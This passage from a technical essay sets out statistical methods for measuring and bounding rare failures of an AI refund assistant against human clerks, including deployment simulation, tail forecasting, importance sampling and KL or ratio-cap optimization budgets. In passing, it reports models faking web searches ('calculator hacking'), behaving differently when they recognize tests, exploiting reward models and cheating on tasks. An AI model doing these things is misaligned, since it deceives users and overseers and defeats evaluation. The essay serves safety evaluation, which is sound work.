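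Next, the company draws cases at random, has the assistant handle them and grades each one. The share of cases in which the event occurs gives an estimated rate, which needs a confidence interval. The usual interval relies on a normal approximation that fails when the rate is near zero, so statisticians use an exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval. With three events in 100,000 cases, the exact 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8 per 100,000.

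This calculation assumes that the cases are independent. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a test set whose rows came from a small inventory of seed phrases. Rows that share a seed are correlated, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of seeds than to the number of rows. If the company produces 10,000 test cases by varying 200 templates, they may provide little more information than 200 independent cases.

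The company then repeats the whole procedure for the clerks, with the same event, situations and grading. This last step is the hardest.

### What a count of zero shows

If an event has probability $p$ in each case, a sample of $n$ independent cases contains none with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which an empty sample would still have a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

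By the rule of three, if no payments are misdirected in 10,000 cases, the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains, for small medical trials, that only the numerator changes for other confidence levels. It is 3 at 95% confidence and 4.6 at 99%.

Some standard software estimates uncertainty with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed cases. If none of those cases contains the event, no resample will either, and the resulting interval can run from zero to zero, wrongly implying that the event is impossible (*Scoring What Matters*, 2026).

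A sample that contains no rare events can also be mistaken for a finding. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) studied how models respond when their tools fail at various rates. In a first analysis, all 90 groups of trials at the three lowest failure rates contained no failures, because there were too few trials. On a summary curve, this would have looked as if the effect had disappeared. The paper recommends checking the number of events in each group before interpreting such a curve.

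The table shows how many cases the company needs. The comparisons assume a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| What the company wants to show | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Rate below 1 in 10,000, with no events seen | 30,000 |
| Rate below 1 in 100,000, with no events seen | 300,000 |
| Rate below 1 in a million, with no events seen | 3 million |
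| A difference between 1 and 2 in 100,000 | 2.4 million on each side |
| A difference between 1 and 2 in a million | 24 million on each side |
| A difference between 1 and 10 in a million | about 1 million on each side |

Comparisons take so many cases because both counts vary by chance. For two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ near zero, the number of cases on each side is roughly

$$n = \frac{7.85\,(p_1 + p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2},$$

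where 7.85 reflects the chosen significance level and power. With 2.4 million cases on each side, the company would expect about 24 events from the clerks and 47 from the assistant, which is just far enough apart to be convincing.

### The clerks' rate is also an estimate

The same arithmetic applies to human records. If the company examines 10,000 of the clerks' cases and finds no misdirected payment, it has shown only that their rate is below 0.03%. If the assistant also handles 10,000 test cases without misdirecting a payment, the two results are identical, but the clerks' rate could be one in a million and the assistant's nearly 300 in a million. To show that the clerks' rate is no more than one in a million, the company would need three million cases with no misdirected payment, which is three years of its records.

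The records also have to be complete. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for serious harm when they report that a drug caused none. *Missing data as data* notes that a city where 99% of residents report no burglaries is probably safer than one where only 10% respond and report none.

Clerks' mistakes may be recorded only when a customer complains, and some customers never do. If only one mistake in five is recorded, three million cases with no recorded mistake support an upper limit of five in a million instead of one. Underreporting can also make the assistant look worse than it is. If auditors check every payment the assistant makes against bank records but rely on complaints for the clerks, an assistant with exactly the human error rate will appear to make five times as many mistakes.

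Drug regulators face a similar problem with side effects that doctors report voluntarily after a drug goes on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against calculating frequencies from these reports and recommends applying the rule of three to trial patients instead. The rule can overstate the frequency of a side effect that no trial patient had. A company could likewise use complaints to learn which mistakes clerks make, then audit a random sample of cases to estimate how often those mistakes occur.

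### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used large-scale counting to forecast how often their own models would misbehave after release. They took conversations that ChatGPT users had held with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Another language model, the grader, checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The share of replies with each kind was its forecast rate. The researchers later ran the same grader on real conversations with the newer model to check the forecasts.

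The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the most recent model, they fixed the final method after the release but before looking at the outcomes. The other forecasts were retrospective.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compared rates forecast by simulation with actual rates for 60 combinations of model and misbehavior. The two had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Where a rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before predicted it in 7. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same. It was more accurate than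 that assumption for 8 of the 11 misbehaviors whose rates changed substantially, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates didn't.

The high correlation is evidence that replaying conversations reproduces what the grader would find after release. It isn't independent evidence that the grader is right, because the same grader produced both numbers.

OpenAI puts the lower limit of the method at about one event in 200,000 messages. The researchers had roughly 200,000 conversations from each earlier model, which at that rate would contain one example on average. For refund cases of ten messages, the limit is about one case in 20,000, or 50 times the rate at which we assumed clerks misdirect payments.

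Detecting a kind of misbehavior that nobody has listed takes more examples. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds. They assumed that their search would find any kind that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds. To keep the total chance of missing one at 5%, they allowed each a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. A kind has that chance if it occurs in 2.86 of every 100,000 conversations, or an average of 20 times in 700,000. They found no new kind, so under those assumptions they could be 95% confident that any new kind was no more common than that.

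The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking," in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases in 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change from the previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been much more accurate. Chance doesn't explain an error this large, because 1.7 in 100,000 amounts to three or four events in 200,000 replies, and the exact 95% interval for so few events ends at about 5 in 100,000.

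To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment again. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference between the new answers and the real ones, beyond chance, had to come from the simulated environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its contribution, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. An interval computed from the simulated cases can't account for this error, because it reflects only random variation from sampling.

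The refund company could replay its own transcripts this way, but it would need a realistic substitute for the payment system so that the assistant's mistakes didn't move real money. In a separate test on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools. When the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, another model mistook its sessions for real ones 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

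The company would also have to continue each case to the end. Williams and colleagues generated only one reply per conversation, and early trials with several turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts. But if the company replaced only one message in a clerk's case, it would almost entirely miss what the assistant does after it has itself skipped the identity check. Measuring KL divergence on human transcripts has the same limitation.

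### Forecasting from the largest probabilities

Even when a rare event never occurs in testing, a language model's probabilities can help us estimate how likely it was. For example, an assistant may misdirect no payments in either of two conversations, even though its chance of doing so was one in a thousand in the first and one in a trillion in the second. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these probabilities to predict what will happen over many more queries than a developer can test.

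They measure the probability $p$ that the model will show a given behavior in response to each test query. They then convert it to a score, $s = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions the upper tail of these scores follows a simple pattern:

$$\ln(\text{share of queries scoring above } s) \approx a s + b.$$

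The method fits this line to the ten highest scores and extends it to scores that only a larger set of queries would reach.

Suppose the riskiest refund conversation in 100 has a probability of $e^{-12}$, or six in a million, of producing a wrong payment, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of $e^{-9}$, or about one in 8,000. Having ten times as many conversations has multiplied the exponent by 0.75. If the pattern continues, the probability is about 0.12% for the riskiest in 10,000 and about 2.2% for the riskiest in a million. The company could therefore use 1,000 conversations to predict wrong payments at a larger scale, even if none of those conversations produced one.

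Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 queries, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried for that task, it was that close 72% of the time. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

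A factor of ten is useful for deciding whether to investigate but too coarse for comparing the assistant with clerks. The forecasts are also sensitive to the choice of test queries, since they depend on only ten of them. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, because a model can calculate that directly, but harmful information can take many forms. In a smaller experiment, the researchers estimated the probability of any useful answer by sampling up to 500 replies to each query. The forecasts remained accurate, but the sampling took much more computation.

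This method suits the payment decision better than a written answer because a payment command is short and has a fixed format. The company can calculate the probability that the assistant pays without checking identity at the point where it could do so. But the forecast assumes that later customers resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues changed only the number of queries, whereas a new fraud scheme would change the kind of query.

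### Making the event common, then correcting for it

If an event is too rare to sample, statisticians can sample from a different distribution in which it is common and then correct for the change. This is importance sampling. Let $\pi$ be the assistant and $g$ a modified version that produces the event more often. The company draws $k$ cases $y_1, \dots, y_k$ from $g$ and computes

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(y_i)}{g(y_i)}\, E(y_i),$$

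where $E(y_i)$ is 1 if the case contains the event and 0 otherwise. The ratio gives less weight to cases that $g$ produces too often. The estimate is unbiased as long as $g$ gives some probability to every form of the event that the assistant might produce.

For example, suppose the event has a probability of one in 10,000 under the assistant and one in ten under $g$. A sample of 500 cases from the assistant would contain no events 95% of the time. A sample of 500 from $g$ would contain about 50 events with an average weight of 1/1,000, which gives the correct estimate of one in 10,000.

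Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling to estimate how likely five open models were to give a harmful answer to each of 313 harmful requests. With 500 to 1,000 samples per request, it matched direct estimates from 10,000 samples. It could estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

Some of their estimates are far lower, including one of $5 \times 10^{-12}$, and a direct check with 10,000 samples can't confirm a figure that small. If $g$ rarely produces some form of the event, most samples won't include it and the estimate will usually be too low, much as the $k_3$ estimator understates the divergence of a policy that has dropped a common human action.

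The method also magnifies certain grading errors. An ordinary reply has a weight of about 1, because $g$ and the assistant produce it about equally often. If the grader wrongly marks one such reply in a sample of 500 as harmful, the error adds 1/500 to the estimate, 20 times the true rate in the example. The company should therefore have someone check the flagged cases with the largest weights.

A precise estimate for one request may reveal little about others. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. To estimate the rate across all customers, the company would have to combine importance sampling with a representative sample of cases. Whole cases also involve more tokens than the single replies in these experiments. Each case's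 weight is the product of its token ratios, so the weights can vary enormously and a few cases can determine the result.

### Reaching the event in stages

Sequential simulation breaks a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. If $E_1$ must happen before $E_2$, and $E_2$ before the event $E$, then

$$\Pr(E) = \Pr(E_1)\,\Pr(E_2 \mid E_1)\,\Pr(E \mid E_2).$$

Three factors of one in ten make one in 1,000, and a modest sample is enough to estimate each of them.

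Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this idea to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. They generated 1,000 random prompts, kept the 100 that led to the longest answers, and varied those to get 1,000 prompts whose answers were at least as long. They repeated this until enough answers passed the target length. When they tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the successive thresholds were 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens. About a third of the last group reached 20,000, so the estimated probability was $0.1^3 \times 0.335$, or 3.35 in 10,000. This took 3,700 prompts. Sampling that many directly would have produced only about one answer that reached the target.

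The method needs only the model's answers, not its probabilities. The researchers used it in 42 evaluations of 12 models, with between 200 and 3,700 prompts in each evaluation. In the four settings where they compared it with direct sampling, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They don't claim to have validated the method for much rarer events.

A mathematical procedure built the prompts from tokens in a small language model's vocabulary, and few customers would write anything like them. Using a different small model could change the estimated probability by as much as a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore call the results "controlled reference measures" and warn against treating them as rates in actual use.

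Length suits this method because it rises gradually, so there is always a somewhat longer answer to look for. Sending a payment to the wrong account has no such gradations, but the company can use the steps that lead to the mistake. For example, it could measure how often the assistant skips the identity check, restart each of those cases from that point many times, and count how often the money goes to the wrong account. Multiplying the two rates estimates how often payments are misdirected after a skipped check. Payments misdirected despite the check need a separate estimate.

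### Errors that more samples don't remove

All of these methods need a grader to decide whether each case contains the event, and when the event is rare, even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. Suppose a grader wrongly flags one harmless case in 10,000. In a million cases with one real misdirected payment, it flags about 101 cases, of which 100 are false alarms. People can review those 101, but they can't review all million to find events the grader missed. If the grader detects only half of the events, every upper limit from the rule of three doubles. For payments, bank records are a better grader than a language model reading the chat.

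For deception, there may be no such record. Williams and colleagues gave their graders the models' written reasoning, which sometimes shows that a model knows a claim is false. They point out that this method may stop working if future models reason less openly.

Unrealistic situations cause a different error. Even real conversations become outdated as customers change what they ask for, and public ones may come from different users. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's recent conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The forecasts were still informative about common misbehavior, but a collection would be useless for estimating a rare event that depends on an unusual kind of request it doesn't contain.

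A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. Williams and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from real use or from an evaluation. The judges labeled 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those in every conventional test suite. This result favors replaying real cases over inventing them, but it shows only that one model, when asked, couldn't tell simulated conversations from real ones. A more capable assistant might recognize the company's test accounts if they all have the same postcode or no purchase history.

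Finally, a grader for misdirected payments will not flag an assistant that types a meaningless string in one case in 10,000, even if the string appears in the sample. Williams and colleagues' search for unlisted behaviors is meant to catch such cases. The search would have found calculator hacking in simulated conversations before GPT-5.1's release, but this is one fairly common behavior, and the researchers describe the result as limited evidence of the search's sensitivity.

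Checking for more kinds of events helps, but it raises the limit that the company can put on how often each one occurs. If the company looks for 100 kinds of failure in 10,000 cases and finds none, the 0.03% limit applies to any one kind it chose beforehand. To be 95% confident that all 100 rates are below the limit, it has to raise the limit to about 0.08%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) develops limits for the most common kind of event that has not yet appeared in a sample. Such a limit covers only events that someone would have recognized on seeing them.

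### Adding a human rate

None of the studies of deployment simulation, forecasting, importance sampling or sequential simulation measured how often people do the same things as models in the same situations, so they can't show whether a model's rate is higher or lower than the human rate. Some of the events they measured have obvious human counterparts, such as claiming to have finished work that is incomplete.

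To measure a human rate as well, the company could randomly assign incoming cases to clerks or the assistant, then have auditors grade the work without knowing who handled each case. Without random assignment, clerks might keep the difficult cases. Both groups of cases should also come from the same weeks, because Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between neighboring models, although changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this.

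Medical researchers use a similar design. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of 1,250 patients given an inhaled painkiller. Finding no liver problems among them would have shown that the rate was below 2.4 in 1,000. But the researchers expected some emergency patients to have liver problems even without the drug, so they added a similar number of patients treated without it during the same period. They also added a larger group from earlier records to increase the statistical power. The company could combine a randomized comparison with its older transcripts in the same way, if auditors grade both by the same standard.

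At a million cases a year, distinguishing a rate of one mistake in 100,000 from a rate of two in 100,000 would take almost five years. The faster methods can't speed up the measurement of the clerks' mistake rate. Forecasting and importance sampling need probabilities, which clerks can't supply. Sequential simulation requires restarting a case from the same point many times, which the company can't do with a real clerk and customer. It could pay clerks to finish copies of risky cases, but they would know that no money was at stake.

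The company can compare earlier steps, such as skipped checks, much sooner. Telling a skipped-check rate of one in 1,000 from two in 1,000 takes about 24,000 cases on each side, or less than three weeks of work. But clerks and the assistant could skip checks equally often and still misdirect payments at different rates. A clerk may skip the check mostly for customers whose voices she recognizes, while the assistant may skip it for anyone who sounds impatient enough, including a fraudster.

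## Choosing the metric that sets the improvement budget

Counting misdirected payments can confirm that a finished assistant is safe enough, but it takes hundreds of thousands of cases, and the company can't repeat that after every training update. The company therefore needs a budget that limits the assistant during training.

A good budget metric limits harm that nobody has listed, since the company can name misdirected and double payments but not everything else that might go wrong. The company must also be able to compute the metric during training, or choose the assistant's behavior by a method that can't exceed the budget. The budget also has to leave room for improvement, because with a budget of zero the assistant can only copy the clerks.

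### The case for each metric

Total KL over a trajectory is the most convenient candidate. The company can compute it from log-probabilities, and Cohen and colleagues showed that software can hold an agent to a fixed total for each episode. They favor it because a limit on the KL from trusted people's actual behavior rules out anything those people never do. But such a limit only weakly restricts things that people do very rarely.

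Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures should replace the usual KL penalty. If the proxy reward correlates with the true reward, their theorem gives a lower bound on the true reward without requiring anyone to specify it. Chi-squared also penalizes unusual actions much more heavily than KL does. If an action goes from being 148 times as likely as under the reference to 22,000 times, its KL penalty doubles from 5 to 10, while its chi-squared penalty rises from 147 to about 22,000. They expect the choice between penalizing occupancy and penalizing action probabilities to matter for models that hold long conversations or use tools, as the refund assistant does.

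The divergence is hard to measure because a discriminator has to learn the occupancy ratios from samples, and 10,000 of the clerks' cases will most likely contain no misdirected payment. The company can penalize the estimated divergence during training, but it can't guarantee that the true divergence stays within a budget.

Capping the probability ratio of whole cases gives the strongest protection against harms nobody has listed because it limits every kind of harm by the same factor, as in Jessica Taylor's argument for quantilizers. The company can enforce the cap through how it samples, but the cap also restricts rare good behavior.

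The company's lawyers care about how often payments are misdirected, and measuring this doesn't require an imitation model. But a count covers only the events on the list, and it is too slow to guide training. If the company used the count as a training penalty, with an automated grader flagging bad payments, training would reward the assistant for bad payments the grader misses as well as for correct ones. The count is more useful as a check that the company keeps out of training.

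### The refund budget

Suppose the clerks misdirect one payment in a million cases and the company will tolerate ten in a million. The table shows how strict each limit must be to guarantee, by itself, that errors stay within that tolerance, and how much the average of any score between 0 and 1 can then rise.

| Metric | Largest limit that guarantees at most ten in a million | Largest possible rise in the average score |
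|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.000009 | 0.000009 |
| KL divergence | 0.000014 nats | 0.003 |
| Chi-squared | 0.00008 | 0.0045 |
| Ratio cap | 10 | 0.9 |

The KL figure in the last column comes from Pinsker's inequality. If customers rate the assistant from one to five stars, a rise of 0.003 is about a hundredth of a star, which is too small to justify training an assistant.

With a ratio cap of 10, the company can use best-of-10 sampling or a quantilizer that keeps the top 10%. If the clerks' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, best-of-10 raises the average score from 0.50 to 0.91, and the quantilizer raises it to 0.95. The KL divergence of best-of-10 can reach 1.4 nats, 100,000 times the KL budget in the table, yet best-of-10 guarantees the same limit on misdirected payments.

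The result is similar for scores that follow a normal distribution. Aouad and colleagues show that if rewards have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the budget is $K$ nats, the average gain is at most

$$\frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

for every positive number $t$. The bound is tightest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. A budget of 0.000014 nats therefore allows a gain of about 0.005 standard deviations, while best-of-10 gains about 1.5.

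Ratios multiply from message to message in a live conversation, so the assistant could choose among ten drafts of one message, three drafts of each of two messages, or two drafts of each of three. It should use the extra drafts where a better answer matters most, such as in the reply to a disputed claim, and send its first draft everywhere else.

The company also has to consider harms worse than a misdirected payment, because the cap allows all of them to become ten times as common. If the company would accept some event, such as exposing the whole customer database, becoming at most twice as common, the cap has to be 2.

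### When the imitation model errs more than people

The guarantee assumes that the imitation model misdirects payments as rarely as the clerks do. If the model does it five times in a million cases, a cap of 10 allows 50, and the company has to lower the cap to 2 to bring the limit back to ten. If the model does it 100 times in a million, imitation alone exceeds the tolerated rate, and no cap can help because a cap can't be lower than 1. A KL budget can't help either, because even a budget of zero permits everything the imitation model does.

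The company should therefore test the imitation model before setting the cap. Unlike the clerks, the model can be tested on as many simulated cases as the company can afford. By the rule of three, 600,000 cases with no misdirected payment support a cap of 2, and three million support a cap of 10. Importance sampling could reduce the number of cases needed. Testing the final assistant directly for the same tolerated rate would take only 300,000 cases, but the company can reuse a test of the imitation model for every assistant it builds from that model.

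Even a passed test covers only the events the graders looked for. For harms they didn't look for, the guarantee is that the assistant causes them at most ten times as often as the imitation model does, and in unfamiliar situations the imitation model may do things no clerk would. The pessimistic imitator that Cohen and colleagues recommend would remove this gap, but nobody has built a practical one.

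If the company trains its next imitation model on transcripts the assistant produced, that model may already misdirect payments ten times as often as the clerks. Another cap of 10, measured from the new model, would then allow a hundredfold increase over the clerks' rate. The company can prevent this by training each imitation model only on human cases.

### Finding a budget by experiment

A developer who doesn't need a guarantee about rare events can look for the budget at which optimization stops helping. The best-known experiment of this kind, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), started from GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human demonstrations. It used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment and treated that model's score as the true reward. The fixed model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers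 used to train and check proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

They wrote $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and found that two formulas fitted the gain in true reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d),$$

where $R_{\text{RL}}$ is the gain from reinforcement learning and the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. They chose the best-of-n formula using results from up to 1,000 draws, then tested it on up to 60,000.

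The best-of-n formula peaks when the KL divergence is $(a/2b)^2$. With the invented values $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.1$, the peak is at 9 nats, where the gain is 0.9. The gain is 0.675 at 2.25 nats and zero at 36 nats. Whatever the constants are, a quarter of the KL at the peak gives three quarters of the greatest gain for best-of-n and about 85% for reinforcement learning. A developer who is uncertain where the peak is therefore has good reason to stop well before it, since doing so gives up little average reward.

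A KL budget measured with one optimization method doesn't carry over to another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and that its true score started to fall at a higher KL. They conclude that KL is a poor way to compare how much two methods have optimized. They also found that adding a KL penalty didn't improve the true score at any given KL and had much the same effect as stopping training earlier, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

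Later experiments support the general shape of the curve more than any particular budget. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of true reward. Aouad and colleagues got a similar fit for the effect of more preference data, even with a third of the labels randomly changed. They haven't yet tested the rule on human preferences or on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

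Evidence is mixed on whether the usable KL budget depends on model size. Gao and colleagues found that true reward peaked at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. But *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) found differences between sizes in Pythia models trained with a bonus for randomness instead of a penalty for leaving the reference. The model with 2.8 billion parameters overoptimized severely, while those with 1 and 6.9 billion didn't immediately collapse at similar KL values.

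The company therefore has to measure its own curve. It could train versions of the assistant at 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 nats per case, have auditors grade 1,000 cases from each without seeing the customer ratings, and find where the auditors' scores stop rising.

### Strength and human likeness in Diplomacy

Gao and colleagues measured only whether answers got better, while researchers studying the board game Diplomacy also measured whether play stayed humanlike. In Diplomacy, seven players move at the same time as they compete for control of a map of Europe, and they usually need one another's help to succeed. In the "no-press" version, they can't talk and can cooperate only through their moves. A program trained only against copies of itself can learn conventions that people don't share.

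In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an imitation model on human games. On each turn, their program searched for a strong choice among up to 30 moves that were likely under the imitation model, with a penalty of $\lambda$ times KL(program, imitation model). As the search continues, the program's probabilities approach an exponential reweighting of the imitation model's, with each move's estimated value as its score and $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$.

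The imitation model predicted human moves well but played weakly. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the program predicted them about as well and scored 1.4 times as much. With a lighter penalty, $\lambda = 0.001$, it scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty and predicted human moves about 6% better.

In chess and Go, search guided by a human-trained model also improved both playing strength and prediction of human moves. For chess players rated around 1900, it raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 53.2% to 54.3%. That search penalized KL in the opposite direction, and Jacob and colleagues say they haven't found the exact form of the penalty to be critical. This is plausible for average strength and for predicting the most likely move, but the direction still deserves attention when the concern is rare new behavior.

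In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) added reinforcement learning and tested the resulting program, Diplodocus, against people. The tournament had 62 human participants and 200 games, each between one program and six people who didn't know which player was the program. Two versions of Diplodocus came first and third by Elo rating among the 43 participants who played at least five games. A program trained by self-play without human data came 32nd. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the margins of error were too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people.

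Staying close to human play accounts for only part of this success. Diplodocus also benefited from predicting people well, even where it didn't play as they would. After the first turn, it chose its own moves with a very light penalty (0.0001) for departing from the imitation model, but it predicted that other players would stay closer to that model.

A penalty weight alone also guarantees little about how far the policy moves from human behavior. Jacob and colleagues prove that in the long run the KL divergence is at most the largest possible reward divided by $\lambda$. For scores between 0 and 1, that is 10 nats per turn at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 1,000 nats at $\lambda = 0.001$. The company could choose a weight with the same kind of experiment, but it would have to measure the resulting distance separately.

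### What the averages leave out

None of these results would reveal a rise in rare events. The Diplomacy researchers measured how well a program predicted human moves by checking whether its most probable move matched the human's. A move the program makes once in 1,000 turns is never its most probable one, so it doesn't affect that figure. Each version of Diplodocus played only 50 tournament games, and a kind of blunder that never appeared in them could still occur in about 6% of games.

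The company's own reward curve has the same problem. Suppose training increases misdirected payments from one in a million cases to one in 1,000, and auditors score each of them 0 instead of 1. The average score falls by 0.001. If auditors grade 1,000 cases per version and scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error is 0.008, about eight times the drop, so the company would choose the same budget with or without the extra mistakes. Gao and colleagues note that a very small, well-targeted change could substantially alter a policy's behavior within a small KL budget.

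Measuring losses in dollars instead of scores doesn't solve this. If ten payments in a million are lost, at $10,000 each, the average loss is 10 cents per payment. But about nine in ten samples of 10,000 payments contain no lost payments, so their measured loss is zero.

### Do developers still penalize KL?

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL penalty for moving away from a purely predictive base model. Practice in 2026 is more varied. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty as typical when the reward comes from human preferences, because without it the policy may exploit errors in the reward model. The penalty is often measured against the model after supervised fine-tuning.

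When a program checks the answers during training, some researchers keep the penalty and others drop it. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) calls it "commonly added" in such training, while *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) sets the penalty's weight to zero, following work from 2025. A likely reason for dropping it is that an answer checker is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. That reason doesn't apply to the refund company, which has no program that can tell whether a satisfied customer was paid correctly.

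*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applies a reference penalty only to tokens with an advantage of exactly zero, meaning that the reward gives no reason to make them more or less likely. The penalty measures divergence from the fixed initial model instead of the previous round's model. Tokens with a nonzero advantage have no direct penalty, although a harmful change would be most likely to start there. The method also monitors KL(initial, current) on 170 reference examples, but KL in this direction largely misses new behavior. The researchers compare this KL with a threshold of 0.01 only after training, so exceeding the threshold doesn't stop a run automatically.

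These are research papers and a general account of the field, so they don't establish what the largest developers do with their own models.

People also disagree about how much safety the penalty provided. Some see it as accidental quantilization, because developers added it to keep text coherent and, as a side effect, got limited optimization around a roughly human distribution. If so, removing the penalty loses real protection, and so does measuring it from the latest model at each new stage of training. Skeptics reply that the penalty keeps the prose natural but hardly restrains a model's plans, so a model can still cheat on a task by writing fluent paragraphs that lead naturally to the cheating. Kwa and colleagues also argue that KL regularization can't by itself explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

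The comparison with quantilization is right in principle, but the amount of protection depends on the penalty weight. For a score between 0 and 1, a weight of 0.1 on the KL of the whole reply means that the ideal optimum makes no reply more than $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely. This is the same cap as for a quantilizer that keeps only the top one in 22,000 replies, and it would let a one-in-a-million event happen in up to 2.2% of cases. Guaranteeing a cap of 10 requires a weight of at least 0.43. With no penalty the ideal optimum has no such cap, so the penalty did give some protection against rare events, but probably much less than its supporters suggest. I think its clearest benefit was keeping text coherent and slowing the exploitation of reward models.

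### A procedure for the refund assistant

The ratio cap should limit the improvement, because it is the only candidate that limits harms the company hasn't listed and still allows a useful gain. The company first decides what rate of misdirected payments it will tolerate, then tests the imitation model to find an upper limit on its rate. Dividing the tolerated rate by this upper limit gives the cap, which the company lowers if a worse harm requires it. If the result is below 1, the company needs a better imitation model or a separate safeguard, such as software that blocks payments to unverified accounts.

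It then enforces the cap by sampling complete messages from the imitation model and using the score to choose among them. Generating ten drafts takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, but only for the messages where the assistant does this.

If that costs too much or improves too little, the company may decide to train a network. It then loses the guarantee, and during training it uses total KL per case as its working limit, set well before its own reward curve peaks. The company should measure this KL from the fixed imitation model, on cases the assistant itself has handled.

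Before release, the company checks the result with measurements that it has kept out of training.

| Check | Finding that should stop release |
|---|---|
| Sampling records | A case in which the numbers of drafts multiply to more than the cap |
| Total KL on fresh cases, if the company trained a network | A total above the budget, or a large share of it at payment decisions |
| Situations reached and actions taken | More skipped identity checks than among clerks handling similar cases |
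| Auditors' scores | Scores that fall while customer ratings rise |
| Bank records from simulated cases | More than one misdirected payment in 474,000 cases |
| Search for unlisted behavior | Any serious harm that the company can't explain and fix |

The bank-record check allows one mistake so that a careful assistant is less likely to fail through bad luck. Passing a test that allows no misdirected payments in 300,000 cases would also show with 95% confidence that the rate is below ten in a million, but an assistant exactly as careful as the clerks would fail it 26% of the time. Allowing one mistake in 474,000 cases gives the same confidence, and that assistant would fail only about 8% of the time. The company has to choose the number of cases in advance, because adding more after a failure until the assistant passes would weaken the result.

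The company should also stop the release if the test is too small. If the test found no misdirected payments in 10,000 cases, for example, the true rate could still be 30 times what the company will tolerate. In the meantime, the company could let the assistant talk to customers, with a clerk approving every payment.
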